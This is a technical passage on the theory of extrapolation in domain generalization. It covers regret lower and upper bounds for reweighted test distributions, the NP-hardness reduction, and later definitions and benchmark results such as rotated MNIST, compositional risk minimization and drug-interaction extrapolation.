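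which rises at first as $\beta$ moves away from zero and then falls without limit. The adversary looks at the learner's $\beta$ before replying. If $|\beta|<1$, it plays the combination, on which the learner's loss is at least 0. If $|\beta|\ge1$, it plays $f_1$, and the loss is at least 1. The learner therefore never collects the very negative losses that the combination offers far from zero, although a fixed predictor placed there would have.

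Let $a$ be the number of rounds in which the adversary plays the combination. If $a\le T/2$, the predictor $\beta=0$ has a total loss of 0, and the learner's loss is at least 1 in each of the other $T-a$ rounds. If $a>T/2$, a predictor with $\beta^2=1+3/\alpha$ has a total loss below $-T/2$, while the learner's total is at least 0. The regret is at least $T/2$ in both cases.

(The paper lets $\beta$ be any real number. The total loss then has no minimum once the combination has come up, so regret is infinite. Limiting $\beta$ to a range that includes $\sqrt{1+3/\alpha}$ removes this problem without affecting the proof.)

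ERM shows the pattern, for example, when $\alpha=1$ and $\beta$ ranges from −2 to 2. The combination is $1.5\beta^2-\beta^4$, which is 0 at $\beta=0$ and −10 at $\beta=2$, while $f_1$ is 0 and 4 at the same points. The total past risk is always lowest at 0 or at the two ends, so ERM only needs to compare 0 and 2 (−2 is equivalent).

| Round | ERM's choice | Adversary's reply | ERM's loss | Total so far for $\beta=2$ |
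|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | combination | 0 | −10 |
| 2 | 2 | $f_1$ | 4 | −6 |
| 3 | 2 | $f_1$ | 4 | −2 |
| 4 | 2 | $f_1$ | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | combination | 0 | −8 |
| 6 | 2 | $f_1$ | 4 | −4 |
| 7 | 2 | $f_1$ | 4 | 0 |

After seven rounds, ERM has a total loss of 20, while either fixed choice would have a total loss of zero. If ERM breaks the tie by choosing 0, the pattern repeats and its regret grows by 20 every seven rounds.

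A learner that tossed a coin between 0 and 2 in every round would do much better on this sequence, with an expected total loss of 0 and therefore no expected regret. Tossing a coin has no such advantage when the losses are convex, because playing the average of the two options does at least as well. Here, the average is $\beta=1$, which has a loss of 0.5 on the combination and is worse than either option.

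The coin helps the learner only if the adversary cannot see how it landed. Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, prove that no deterministic learner can guarantee sublinear regret on general non-convex losses, because an adversary can predict the learner's next choice. They also show that, against the kind of randomized learner they study, an adversary who knows all the earlier choices but not the current random draw can do no more damage than one who fixes the whole sequence beforehand. Theorem 2 therefore depends on test distributions that respond to the exact predictor in use. Spammers can respond this way by testing messages on a deployed filter, but patients at a new hospital do not.

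### A search with nothing left to learn

Rosenfeld and colleagues' other two theorems assume a weaker adversary, who must choose all the weights before the first round. Theorem 3 states that sublinear regret is still NP-hard to achieve. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which would prove that P = NP.

The proof starts from a graph, a set of vertices with edges joining some pairs. The task is to find the size $\gamma$ of the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) describes a related task, finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. If edges join users who are not friends, this means finding 300 vertices with no edge between any two.

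A 1965 theorem by Motzkin and Straus turns the search into a minimization. Give each vertex $v$ a share $\beta_v\ge0$, with the shares summing to one. Then

$$\frac1\gamma=\min_\beta\Big[\sum_v\beta_v^2+2\sum_{\text{edges }uv}\beta_u\beta_v\Big].$$

The first sum favours spreading the shares over many vertices, and the second penalizes putting them on vertices that share an edge. In a path of three vertices $a$–$b$–$c$, the expression in brackets is

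$$\beta_a^2+\beta_b^2+\beta_c^2+2\beta_a\beta_b+2\beta_b\beta_c.$$

It equals 1 with all the weight on one vertex, 7/9 with a third on each vertex, and 1/2 with half on $a$ and half on $c$. The last value is the minimum, so $\gamma=2$, which is the size of the largest unconnected set, $\{a,c\}$.

For a graph with $n$ vertices, the reduction uses two domains with risks

$$f_1=\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\Big[n\sum_v\beta_v^2+2\sum_{\text{edges }uv}\beta_u\beta_v\Big],\qquad f_2=\frac{n-1}{\alpha}\sum_v\beta_v^2.$$

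Both are strongly convex, because the large multiple of $\sum\beta_v^2$ in $f_1$ outweighs the edge terms. Weights of $1+\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ cancel all but one of the $n$ copies of $\sum\beta_v^2$ and leave the expression in the Motzkin–Straus theorem. For the path, this expression is not convex. When $b$ holds the entire share, the slope is zero in every direction the shares can move, so gradient descent started there stays at a loss of 1, twice the minimum.

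The adversary plays this one combination in every round. Knowing that in advance would not help the learner, because the only difficulty is minimizing a known function. If the learner's average regret falls below $1/n$, its average loss lies between $1/\gamma$ and $2/\gamma$, which gives $\gamma$ to within a factor of two, and even that approximation is NP-hard to compute.

Sublinear regret does not by itself bring average regret below $1/n$ after a number of rounds polynomial in $n$, though the proof also assumes that it does so by definition. A learner could check one set of vertices per round and play equal shares on the best unconnected set found so far. It would finish after $2^n$ rounds, and its loss never exceeds 1, so its regret would be at most $2^n$ however long the game went on. This regret is sublinear in $T$, and the learner does little work in any one round. The reduction does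 establish that, unless P = NP, no efficient learner can always get its average regret below $1/n$ within polynomially many rounds.

### What "exponentially" means

Rosenfeld and colleagues describe their result as an exponential computational gap between interpolation and extrapolation. For interpolation, ERM minimizes a strongly convex function, which standard methods do in polynomial time. For extrapolation, Theorem 3 rules out polynomial time only if P ≠ NP. Most researchers expect that it is, but Computational Complexity still listed the question as open in December 2026.

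Many running times lie between polynomial and exponential, so P ≠ NP would not imply that the search takes exponential time. That stronger claim usually rested on the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c>0$. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three variables each. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the hypothesis implied that finding the largest group of mutual friends among $n$ people also takes exponential time.

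OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential $2^{cn}$ with $c > 0$. The refutation also applies to the problem in Theorem 3, because a 3-SAT formula with a number of variables proportional to $n$ can express the condition that a graph has an unconnected set of a given size. The search behind the "exponential" gap therefore takes less than exponential time. If P ≠ NP, extrapolation still takes more than polynomial time in the worst case.

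### Regret of order √T

Theorem 4 shows that even a learner with unlimited computing power must have regret of at least order $\sqrt T$ against an adversary who fixes the sequence in advance. For mixtures, ERM's regret is only of order $\log T$.

The proof borrows a lower bound from prediction with expert advice. In each round, several experts announce predictions $\theta_t$, and the learner combines them with weights $\delta$ that sum to one. The outcome $y_t$ then determines the loss $\ell(\delta\cdot\theta_t,y_t)$. Under some losses, no learner can keep its regret relative to the best expert below order $\sqrt T$. Rosenfeld and colleagues define

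$$f_1=\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\big[\ell(\delta\cdot\theta_t,y_t)+\|\delta\|^2\big],\qquad f_2=\frac1\alpha\|\delta\|^2,$$

so that weights of $1+\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ leave only the experts' loss.

This proof does not quite fit the game, because the game fixes the domains at the start, while the first risk contains the predictions and the outcome of round $t$ and so changes from round to round. The adversary therefore needs a separate domain for every pairing of predictions and outcome that it intends to use.

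The proof also allows any convex loss, which is too broad. If the loss is squared error and one expert always predicts 0 while the other always predicts 1, the problem becomes the two-domain example for mixtures, in which ERM's regret is logarithmic.

A small example with absolute error avoids both problems. Keep the same two experts, and let $\beta$, between 0 and 1, be the weight on the one who predicts 1. The loss is $\beta$ if the outcome is 0 and $1-\beta$ if it is 1. Three fixed domains are enough, with risks

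$$\frac{\beta+\beta^2}{1+\alpha},\qquad\frac{1-\beta+\beta^2}{1+\alpha},\qquad\frac{\beta^2}{\alpha}.$$

Putting a weight of $1+\alpha$ on one of the first two and $-\alpha$ on the third gives $\beta$ or $1-\beta$. If the adversary chooses between these in advance by tossing a fair coin for each round, every learner's expected loss is 1/2 per round. The best fixed choice in hindsight does slightly better, because one outcome usually comes up more often than the other. The expected regret is about $\sqrt{T/2\pi}$, or 12.6 after 1,000 rounds.

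Theorem 4's rate also holds with only the two domains of Theorem 2, although its proof needs many more. At $\alpha=1$, the adversary can draw the combination with probability 2/7 and $f_1$ otherwise. No $\beta$ between −2 and 2 then has an expected loss below 0, but the total loss for $\beta=2$ fluctuates around 0, and whenever it ends up negative, so does the total for the best $\beta$ in hindsight. The learner's expected regret is at least about $2.5\sqrt T$, or 80 after 1,000 rounds.

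In the three-domain example, the combinations are straight lines and therefore convex, so online gradient descent achieves the $\sqrt T$ rate on them with very little computation. Losing curvature slows learning, but the computational hardness of Theorem 3 arises only when the curvature becomes negative.

### ERM with noise

Suggala and Netrapalli supply the matching upper bound with an algorithm called *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader*. In each round it draws a random vector $\sigma$ and chooses

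$$\beta_t=\arg\min_\beta\Big[\sum_{s<t}f_s(\beta)-\sigma\cdot\beta\Big].$$

This is ERM except for $\sigma$, which makes the learner fit a random linear term in addition to all the past tests. The typical size of that term should be of order $\sqrt T$.

The noise makes the learner's choice more stable. The straight-line losses that made ERM fail on mixtures reversed the sign of a small total slope in every round. If the noise shifts that total by a random amount of around 30, one more test seldom changes its sign, and the learner usually stays where it is. More noise means fewer jumps but a poorer fit to the past tests, and the best balance gives regret of order $\sqrt T$. The earlier bound for the same algorithm was weaker, of order $T^{2/3}$.

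The guarantee needs a solver that approximately minimizes a non-convex function, with error that shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$. By Theorem 3, no efficient solver can do this for every set of domains unless P = NP. Suggala and Netrapalli still assume such a solver because, in practice, simple methods such as stochastic gradient descent seem to find good approximate minima even for deep networks. That experience comes mostly from ordinary training losses, and a sum in which some losses have negative weights could be harder to minimize.

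The guarantee also weakens as the number of parameters $d$ grows. Suppose each parameter has a range of length $D$, and changing any one of them changes the loss by at most $L$ times the size of the change. The bound on average regret is then of order $d^{3/2}DL/\sqrt T$, but regret can never exceed $dDL$ per round anyway. With the constants in the proof, the bound improves on this trivial limit only after about $500d$ rounds, or 500 million test distributions for a network with a million parameters. Actual regret may be far lower, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee at a realistic scale.

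Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that ERM, or a noisy variant, is minimax-optimal for both interpolation and extrapolation. Plain ERM attains the best rate for mixtures. The noisy version attains it for negative-weight combinations if the adversary can't see the current noise draw. Both results describe only how regret grows with $T$, without accounting for constants, the number of parameters or the amount of computation.

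After Theorem 4 they also write, wrongly, that ERM remains optimal for extrapolation. Plain ERM is deterministic, so an adversary can compute its seven-round pattern and fix the whole sequence beforehand, which makes ERM's regret grow linearly.

They also infer that proper regularization is essential, and connect this to Sagawa and colleagues' finding that strongly regularized ERM can match group DRO. A lower bound that applies to every learner can't show that regularization is essential, because it limits regularized learners as much as any others. A fixed penalty can play the same role as the noise in convex problems, but not in non-convex problems in general, because a learner with a fixed penalty is still deterministic.

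### The size of the two gaps

The following table gives the best achievable growth of regret, with computing cost left out of the first two columns of results:

| Test distributions | Adversary sees the current predictor | Adversary fixes the tests in advance | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures | $\log T$ | $\log T$ | polynomial |
| Negative-weight combinations | $T$ | $\sqrt T$ | not polynomial if P ≠ NP |

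Rosenfeld and colleagues consider the statistical gap in the middle column "not too large". It is small compared with the gap in the first column, but it could matter a great deal in practice. Ignoring constants, reducing average regret to 0.01 takes about 650 rounds at the logarithmic rate and 10,000 at the square-root rate. Reducing it to 0.001 takes about 9,100 and a million, respectively. Each round is a new test distribution, and most domain generalization datasets contain only a handful.

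### When curvature survives the subtraction

The domains in these theorems are chosen after $\alpha$ is fixed. In Theorem 3, for example, the second risk has a factor of $1/\alpha$, so the domain being subtracted is more sharply curved when $\alpha$ is smaller. The theorems therefore show only that for each $\alpha$ above zero, some set of domains is hard. Two simple conditions guarantee that extrapolation stays easy. The paper does not state these guarantees as theorems, but both follow from the logarithmic upper bound on ERM's regret.

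The first condition limits the weights. Suppose the curvature of every risk lies between $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$, and the negative weights in a combination have a total size of $N$. The positive weights then total $1+N$, because all the weights sum to one. The positive part contributes a curvature of at least $(1+N)\sigma_{\min}$, and the negative part removes at most $N\sigma_{\max}$. The curvature of the combination is therefore at least

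$$(1+N)\sigma_{\min}-N\sigma_{\max}=\sigma_{\min}-N(\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_{\min}),$$

which is positive when

$$N<\frac{\sigma_{\min}}{\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_{\min}}.$$

If the adversary must stay below this limit by a fixed margin, every test risk is strongly convex, and ERM keeps its logarithmic regret as long as the slopes are bounded. With $E$ domains, $N$ can be as large as $(E-1)\alpha$. If the largest curvature is twice the smallest, the limit is 1, so with ten domains $\alpha$ must be below 1/9. If the largest curvature is 100 times the smallest, the negative weights can total only about 1%.

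In the ERM example for Theorem 2, the curvatures range from 1 to 49, so the limit on the negative weight is 1/48, or about 0.02, while the adversary used a negative weight of 1. The condition is cautious because it assumes the worst curvatures coincide. For that pair of risks, every combination remains strongly convex until the negative weight reaches 2/47, or about 0.04.

If all the risks have the same curvature, there is no limit on $N$. For linear models with squared or logarithmic loss, the curvature of the risk depends on the inputs and not on the labels. If the domains have the same distribution of inputs and differ only in how labels depend on inputs, the curvature is therefore the same in every domain and in every combination of them, whatever the weights. So for these models, concept shift alone never makes the repeated game hard in the sense of Theorems 2 and 3. Negative weights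 can still increase the regret. In the guessing game, they widen the range of targets from between 0 and 1 to between $-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$. This multiplies ERM's regret on alternating extremes by roughly $(1+2\alpha)^2$, or nine at $\alpha=1$, but the regret still grows logarithmically.

The second condition does not involve $\alpha$. It requires that the combination be a real distribution, with no negative probabilities, and that the loss on each single example have curvature at least $m>0$. The risk on the combination is then an average of losses with curvature at least $m$, so it also has curvature at least $m$. If the adversary may play only such combinations, ERM again has logarithmic regret, however negative the weights are. A penalty on large parameters provides this curvature, and the penalty is the same for every combination because the weights sum to one.

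If the loss on each example is convex but not strongly convex, the risk on every real distribution is still convex. Gradient descent then achieves the $\sqrt T$ rate efficiently, so the hardness of Theorem 3 disappears, but the slower rate of Theorem 4 can remain. In the three-domain example, suppose that a share $1/(1+\alpha)$ of the first domain's examples have loss $\beta$ and the rest have loss $\beta^2/\alpha$, and that the third domain contains only examples of the second kind. Subtracting the third domain leaves a real distribution in which every example has loss $\beta$, so the test domain lacks the examples that supplied the curvature in training.

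### Negative probabilities in the hard cases

By the same argument, if the loss on every example is convex, a combination with a non-convex risk must give some examples negative probability. The domains that Rosenfeld and colleagues construct for Theorem 2, in their Appendix B, confirm this. Each example has two inputs, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and label 0. The predictor is $\beta^2z_1+\beta z_2$ and the loss is the squared error. At $\alpha=1$ the domains and their combination are:

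| Example $(z_1,z_2)$ | Loss | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,\,1)$ | $\beta^2$ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| $(0,\,\sqrt{1.5})$ | $1.5\beta^2$ | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| $(\sqrt{1.5},\,0)$ | $1.5\beta^4$ | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |

Both domains are real distributions with the required risks, but the adversary's combination assigns a "probability" of 2 to one example and negative probabilities to the others. The domains share no examples, so any negative weight, however small, would be invalid.

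The construction also violates the game's requirement that the loss on each example be strongly convex, because the loss $1.5\beta^4$ has no curvature at $\beta=0$. Adding a small penalty $\varepsilon\beta^2$ to every loss fixes this, and the adversary's strategy still forces linear regret. Theorem 2 therefore still holds, with the negative probabilities as the only source of non-convexity.

The risks in Theorem 3 could come from linear regression in which every label is 0, so that the risk is the average squared prediction. For the three-vertex path, the adversary's combination gives the linear function with coefficients 1, −2 and 1 an average square of −2. Real data would give every linear function a nonnegative average square, including functions like this one whose coefficients lie outside the learner's allowed shares.

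These conditions have little bearing on neural networks, whose loss on a single example is already non-convex in the parameters. Training them can be hard on mixtures, or even on one domain, so Theorem 3 does not separate interpolation from extrapolation for them.

Rosenfeld and colleagues doubt reweighting as a model of extrapolation partly because of the NP-hardness, which suggests to them that further assumptions are needed. Their main reason is that ERM is optimal in their model but fails in practice. This mismatch is weaker evidence than they suggest, because an algorithm can fail badly on its first unusual test and still have the best possible regret over many tests, as ERM does when it is tested repeatedly on the reversed colours of Colored MNIST.

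The negative probabilities are a better reason for doubt, because with a convex loss the computational gap depends entirely on test "domains" that cannot be sampled. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that other restrictions on the adversary could allow stronger guarantees. One such restriction is to allow only distributions without negative probabilities, which restores ERM's logarithmic regret when the loss on each example is strongly convex.

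## Extrapolating in the attributes that define a domain

Negative probabilities arise because reweighting acts directly on the probabilities of examples. One can instead describe each domain by its attributes, such as an angle, a year, or a pairing of bird and background, and define interpolation and extrapolation by their values.

### Domains in order

When a number such as an angle or a date identifies each domain, interpolation means testing at a value between the training values, and extrapolation means testing above the highest or below the lowest. Rotated MNIST has six domains of handwritten digits, rotated by 0 to 75 degrees in steps of 15. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each angle in turn and measured accuracy on it:

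| Held-out angle | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.6% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 96.7% |
| Group DRO | 95.9% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| IRM | 95.9% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 95.5% |

ERM makes three to four times as many errors at the end angles as at the middle ones. *Respecting Domain Relations* (2020) explains that a middle angle has neighbours on both sides, while an end angle has them on only one. But ERM still gets more than 95% of the digits right beyond the training range, and neither group DRO nor IRM does clearly better. The mixture definition doesn't distinguish end angles from middle ones, because each of the six angles, when held out, lies outside the mixtures of the other five, for the same reason as in the 15-degree example.

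In *Evolving Domain Generalization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) conclude from a similar plot that existing methods are good at "interpolation" but not at "extrapolation". They then made the task harder, with 12 domains of only 200 digits each, rotated by 0 to 110 degrees in steps of 10. ERM trained on the earlier angles correctly classified 79.4% of the digits in the last domain.

They also tested what additional domains do for ERM. When they held out the middle domain, accuracy rose with the number of domains and levelled off at about seven. When they held out the next domain in the sequence, extra domains did not help:

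| Number of domains | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the next domain | 80.0% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 79.7% | 79.7% | 75.6% | 77.8% | 69.1% | 74.4% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that domains on both sides of the test domain act like extra training data for it, whereas a longer one-sided sequence moves the centre of the training data further away. Part of the drop may simply occur because, at 10 degrees per step, the longest sequences end near 180 degrees, where a 6 looks like an upright 9.

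Additional domains can also fill gaps in a range instead of extending it. *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition* (2020) notes that even standard training can suffice with 1,000 training domains, because that many domains may cover the variation in the test domains.

ERM's accuracy falls gradually as the test domain gets further from the training domains. In *Generalizing across Temporal Domains with Koopman Operators*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2024) held out the last four of 15 rotated domains. ERM's accuracy was 79.4% on the first of these, then 65.0%, 50.7% and 41.0% on the next three. Accuracy is also lower when the rotation between consecutive domains is larger. *Foresee What You Will Learn* (2023), which used nine domains, reports 90.2% for ERM at 10 degrees per step and 62.0% at 30.

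### Continuing a trend

ERM sometimes does poorly mainly because it weights old and new domains equally. Wang and colleagues built a synthetic task in which the boundary between two classes turns by 12 degrees from each domain to the next. The same input can therefore have different labels in different domains, and no single classifier does well on all of them. ERM trained on all the earlier domains had 63.9% accuracy on the last one. When Zeng and colleagues trained ERM on only the domain nearest to the last one, accuracy was 94.1%.

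Discarding old data hurts accuracy when each domain is small. On the rotated digits, training on only the nearest domain lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 70.2%, while keeping all the domains but giving nearer ones more weight raised it to 82.0%. On yearbook portraits ordered by year, ordinary ERM reached 95.8%, while training on only the nearest domain reached 80.9%.

A learner can also try to predict the next domain. Wang and colleagues look for a map $g$ that turns each domain $D_{i-1}$ into something close to its successor $D_i$, and apply it to the last training domain $D_m$. Write $d$ for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, and $G$ for the range of the loss. Their proof gives, for any predictor $h$,

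$$R_{m+1}(h)\le R_{g(D_m)}(h)+\frac{G}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=2}^{m}d\big(g(D_{i-1}),D_i\big)+\lambda}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ limits how much the map's accuracy varies between steps. For rotated digits, $g$ can rotate every image by another 10 degrees. The sum and $\lambda$ are then both zero, and running ERM on the newly rotated images is effectively training on the test domain.

The steps can be large as long as they are predictable. But $\lambda$ also covers the step to the unseen domain, so assuming that $\lambda$ is small means assuming that the trend will continue. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe $\lambda$.

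Their method trains a network to predict where each class in the next domain will lie in the network's feature space. It reached 87.5% accuracy on the 12-domain digits, 8 points more than ERM. The size of this gain is uncertain, because Zeng and colleagues report exactly the same accuracies for a different method at every number of domains from 7 to 19.

### Combinations of attributes

Domains can also differ in several categorical attributes at once. In the Waterbirds dataset, the attributes are the type of bird and the background. Suppose the training data contain waterbirds on water, landbirds on land and landbirds on water, but no waterbirds on land. Interpolation means testing on the three known groups in new proportions, and extrapolation means testing on the missing group.

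Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, show when this kind of extrapolation is possible. Let $z=(z_1,\dots,z_m)$ list the values of the $m$ attributes. They assume that the distribution of images $x$ in each group has the form

$$p(x\mid z)=\frac{1}{Z(z)}\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{m}E_i(x,z_i)\Big).$$

Each *energy* $E_i$ scores how poorly the image fits one attribute value, and $Z(z)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The energies can be almost any functions of the whole image, but each may depend on only one attribute. The assumption fails if a particular combination of attributes has a distinctive appearance, for example if only waterbirds on land wear leg rings. The distribution of images within each group must also stay the same at test time.

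To find which missing groups are within reach, write each group as a row of zeros and ones, with entries for waterbird, landbird, water and land. The missing group is then a weighted sum of the three known ones:

$$(1,0,0,1)=(1,0,1,0)+(0,1,0,1)-(0,1,1,0).$$

The weights are 1, 1 and −1, and they sum to one. Mahajan and colleagues call the set of all groups that can be written in this way the *discrete affine hull* of the known groups. Because energies add, the same weights apply to the total energies, which gives

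$$p(x\mid\text{waterbird, land})\ \propto\ \frac{p(x\mid\text{waterbird, water})\;p(x\mid\text{landbird, land})}{p(x\mid\text{landbird, water})}.$$

Their first theorem states that any model of the additive form that matches the true distribution on every training group also matches it on every group in the hull. The model's energies may be off by a constant for each group, but normalization removes these constants.

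They also prove that extrapolation beyond the hull is impossible without further assumptions. For example, if the training data contains only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, the hull contains just those two groups, and the data doesn't show which features belong to the bird and which to the background.

The hull grows quickly with the number of known groups. If each of the $m$ attributes has $d$ values, and $d$ is large enough, then $2c(md+d\log d)$ randomly drawn groups are enough to reach all $d^m$ combinations with probability above $1-1/c$. Five attributes with ten values each have 100,000 combinations, and the formula gives about 1,460 draws for a 90% chance of reaching them all. Reaching them all always requires at least 46 distinct groups.

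### Weights on log-densities

Compositional Risk Minimization (CRM) uses negative weights, as risk extrapolation does, but applies them to the logarithms of the densities. Applying the weights 1, 1 and −1 to the log-densities of the three bird groups gives a valid distribution over pictures of the missing group, waterbirds on land. Applying the same weights to the densities themselves would give landbirds on water a negative probability and produce no waterbirds on land.

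Mahajan and colleagues illustrate their method with four normal distributions in the plane, centred at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), all with variance 1 in each direction. The last is missing from training. A weighted sum of the other three log-densities gives exactly the log-density of the missing distribution. The same weighted sum of the densities themselves gives a function with the right mean but the wrong shape. Its value is −0.12 at (1, 1) and 0.04 at (−1, −1), a quarter of the true density there.

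Weighting the log-densities instead of the densities also fixes the earlier example of two normal distributions with means 0 and 1 and variance 1. Weights of −1 and 2 on the densities gave a "variance" of −1. The same weights on the log-densities give a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1, which is what most people would expect from extrapolation. Equal weights of one half give a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1, which no mixture of the two original distributions can match.

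Log-densities do not help when the domains have no examples in common, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Averaging the log-densities of upright images and images rotated by 30 degrees does not produce images rotated by 15 degrees. Mahajan and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every possible image has a positive density in every group.

### What ERM does with a missing combination

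ERM can learn the training distribution perfectly and still fail on the missing group. If every training picture with a land background shows a landbird, predicting "landbird" whenever the background is clearly land is always correct in training. In the example with normal distributions, the missing group is centred at (−1, −1). At that point, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers from the three known groups gives the correct value of the first attribute a probability of 47%, whereas the right probability when all four groups are equally common is 88%.

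CRM first uses ordinary ERM to train a network to predict the whole group. Each group's score is the sum of one energy per attribute and a correction for that group. CRM then adds the missing groups, treats all groups as equally common, and recalculates the corrections from the training images by estimating each group's normalizing constant $Z(z)$, even for groups with no training images. Without the recalculation, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 78.7% to 55.7%.

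Mahajan and colleagues removed one group at a time from the training and validation data of five datasets. The table gives accuracy on the worst test group, averaged over the choice of removed group. Logit correction is an earlier method that adjusts a classifier's scores for how common each group was in training.

| Dataset | ERM, all groups seen | ERM, one missing | Group DRO, one missing | Logit correction, one missing | CRM, all groups seen | CRM, one missing |
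|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.3% | 43.0% | 42.3% | 75.5% | 86.0% | 78.7% |
| CelebA (faces) | 52.0% | 39.0% | 67.8% | 57.4% | 89.0% | 81.8% |
| MetaShift (photographs) | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 68.2% | 74.7% | 73.4% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 68.0% | 7.5% | 34.3% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 58.7% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 61.0% | 55.9% | 61.6% | 65.7% | 70.0% | 67.9% |

By this definition, ERM extrapolates worse than it interpolates, with a gap that ranges from 2.5 points on MetaShift to 60 on MultiNLI. Another method also does better than ERM, whereas group DRO and IRM showed no such advantage on the rotated digits.

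Part of CRM's lead over ERM does not come from extrapolation. On Waterbirds, CRM leads by 24 points when every group is present in training and by 36 when one is missing. On MultiNLI, the lead grows from 7 points to 51 when a group is missing, so most of it comes from handling the missing group. On a sixth dataset, NICO++, whose training data already lack some groups, CRM got 40.3% and ERM 35.3%, a difference about as large as the uncertainty in CRM's result. Unlike ERM, CRM also needs attribute labels for the training data.

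### Predicting two drugs from one

Attributes can also be quantities, such as the doses of two drugs. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) trains on data in which only one input is active at a time and tests on several active together. In this setting, a new dose of a single drug counts as interpolation, while a combination of doses counts as extrapolation, with each dose inside its own training range.

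ERM cannot identify the right rule from such data alone. The functions $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ agree when either dose is zero, so they fit single-drug data equally well, but they differ when both drugs are present.

Šola and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with an assumption about the noise. Their model is

$$Y=\sum_j f_j(X_j)+\sum_k g_k\big(\beta_k^\top X+h_k(\varepsilon)\big),$$

where the random term $\varepsilon$ enters inside the nonlinear functions $g_k$. Suppose there is one such function, its argument is $x_1+x_2+\varepsilon$, and each dose runs from 0 to 1. Without noise, single-drug data would show $g$ only between 0 and 1, while both drugs at full dose require its value at 2. If $\varepsilon$ sometimes exceeds 1, the single-drug data already contain outcomes from that region.

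The learner must fit the whole distribution of outcomes at each dose, because the average outcome doesn't contain this information. Šola and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, single-drug data determine the distribution of outcomes for every combination within the training ranges. One condition is that the interaction part always rises or always falls with $\varepsilon$. The proof does not apply to noise added after the nonlinear functions, as in ordinary regression. Their neural network does not enforce all the assumptions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the trained network's predictions.

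### When the training labels determine the rule

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* uses no probabilities. It orders inputs by level, for example from short sums to long ones. The learner sees the correct labels of all inputs up to some level and must label the rest correctly. A model that adds five-digit numbers perfectly but fails on six-digit numbers has not extrapolated.

The paper's positive results depend on the set of candidate rules. If the set is finite, then for each ordering there is a level after which only the correct rule fits the labels, whichever rule that is. If the set is infinite but can be listed one by one, the learner is still certain to succeed eventually, but the level depends on the rule. In both cases the learner can go through a fixed list of the rules and choose the first one that fits all the labels so far.

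That learner is a form of ERM because it always has zero training error, so ERM can extrapolate exactly in this setting if it chooses suitably among rules that fit the training data equally well. The examples seen so far are not always enough to determine whether it has found the correct rule. Suppose the candidates are "label every number 0" and, for each number, "label this number 1 and all others 0". If the correct rule labels 100 as 1, a learner that lists the all-zero rule first will still choose that rule after seeing the numbers 1 to 50. It will have zero training error but remain wrong until it sees 100.

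### Distance from the mixtures

A different kind of definition keeps the mixtures of the training domains but measures how far outside them the test domain lies. Albuquerque and colleagues measure the distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ by how well a classifier $\eta$ from a chosen family can tell them apart:

$$d(P,Q)=2\sup_\eta\big|P(\eta=1)-Q(\eta=1)\big|.$$

Let $\gamma$ be the distance from the test domain to the nearest mixture, which has weights $\pi_i$, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest distance between any two training domains. For a loss between 0 and 1, their bound is

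$$R_{\text{test}}(h)\le\sum_i\pi_iR_i(h)+\gamma+\epsilon+\text{label mismatch},$$

where the last term measures how much the labelling rule in the test domain differs from that of the mixture. Interpolation means $\gamma=0$, and a larger $\gamma$ means extrapolating further. The bound holds for every predictor, but ERM only tries to keep the training risks low.

Rosenfeld and colleagues object that the bound grows linearly with both $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$. This is a serious weakness because these distances can reach 2, while no risk exceeds 1. If a classifier from the family can tell two training domains apart with 75% accuracy, $\epsilon$ is at least 1 and the bound is useless. A classifier can tell upright digits from digits rotated by 60 degrees much more accurately than that, so the bound would allow any error rate on digits rotated by 75 degrees, where ERM is wrong only 3.3% of the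 time.

As with test domains inside the mixtures, $\epsilon$ is unnecessary if all domains share one labelling rule, provided that this rule is among the candidate predictors and that $\gamma$ uses the same family of classifiers as $\epsilon$. The risk in the test domain can then exceed the weighted average of the training risks by at most $\gamma$. Dropping $\epsilon$ also removes one way that adding a training domain can make the bound worse. The new domain cannot move the mixtures farther from the test domain, but it can increase $\epsilon$.

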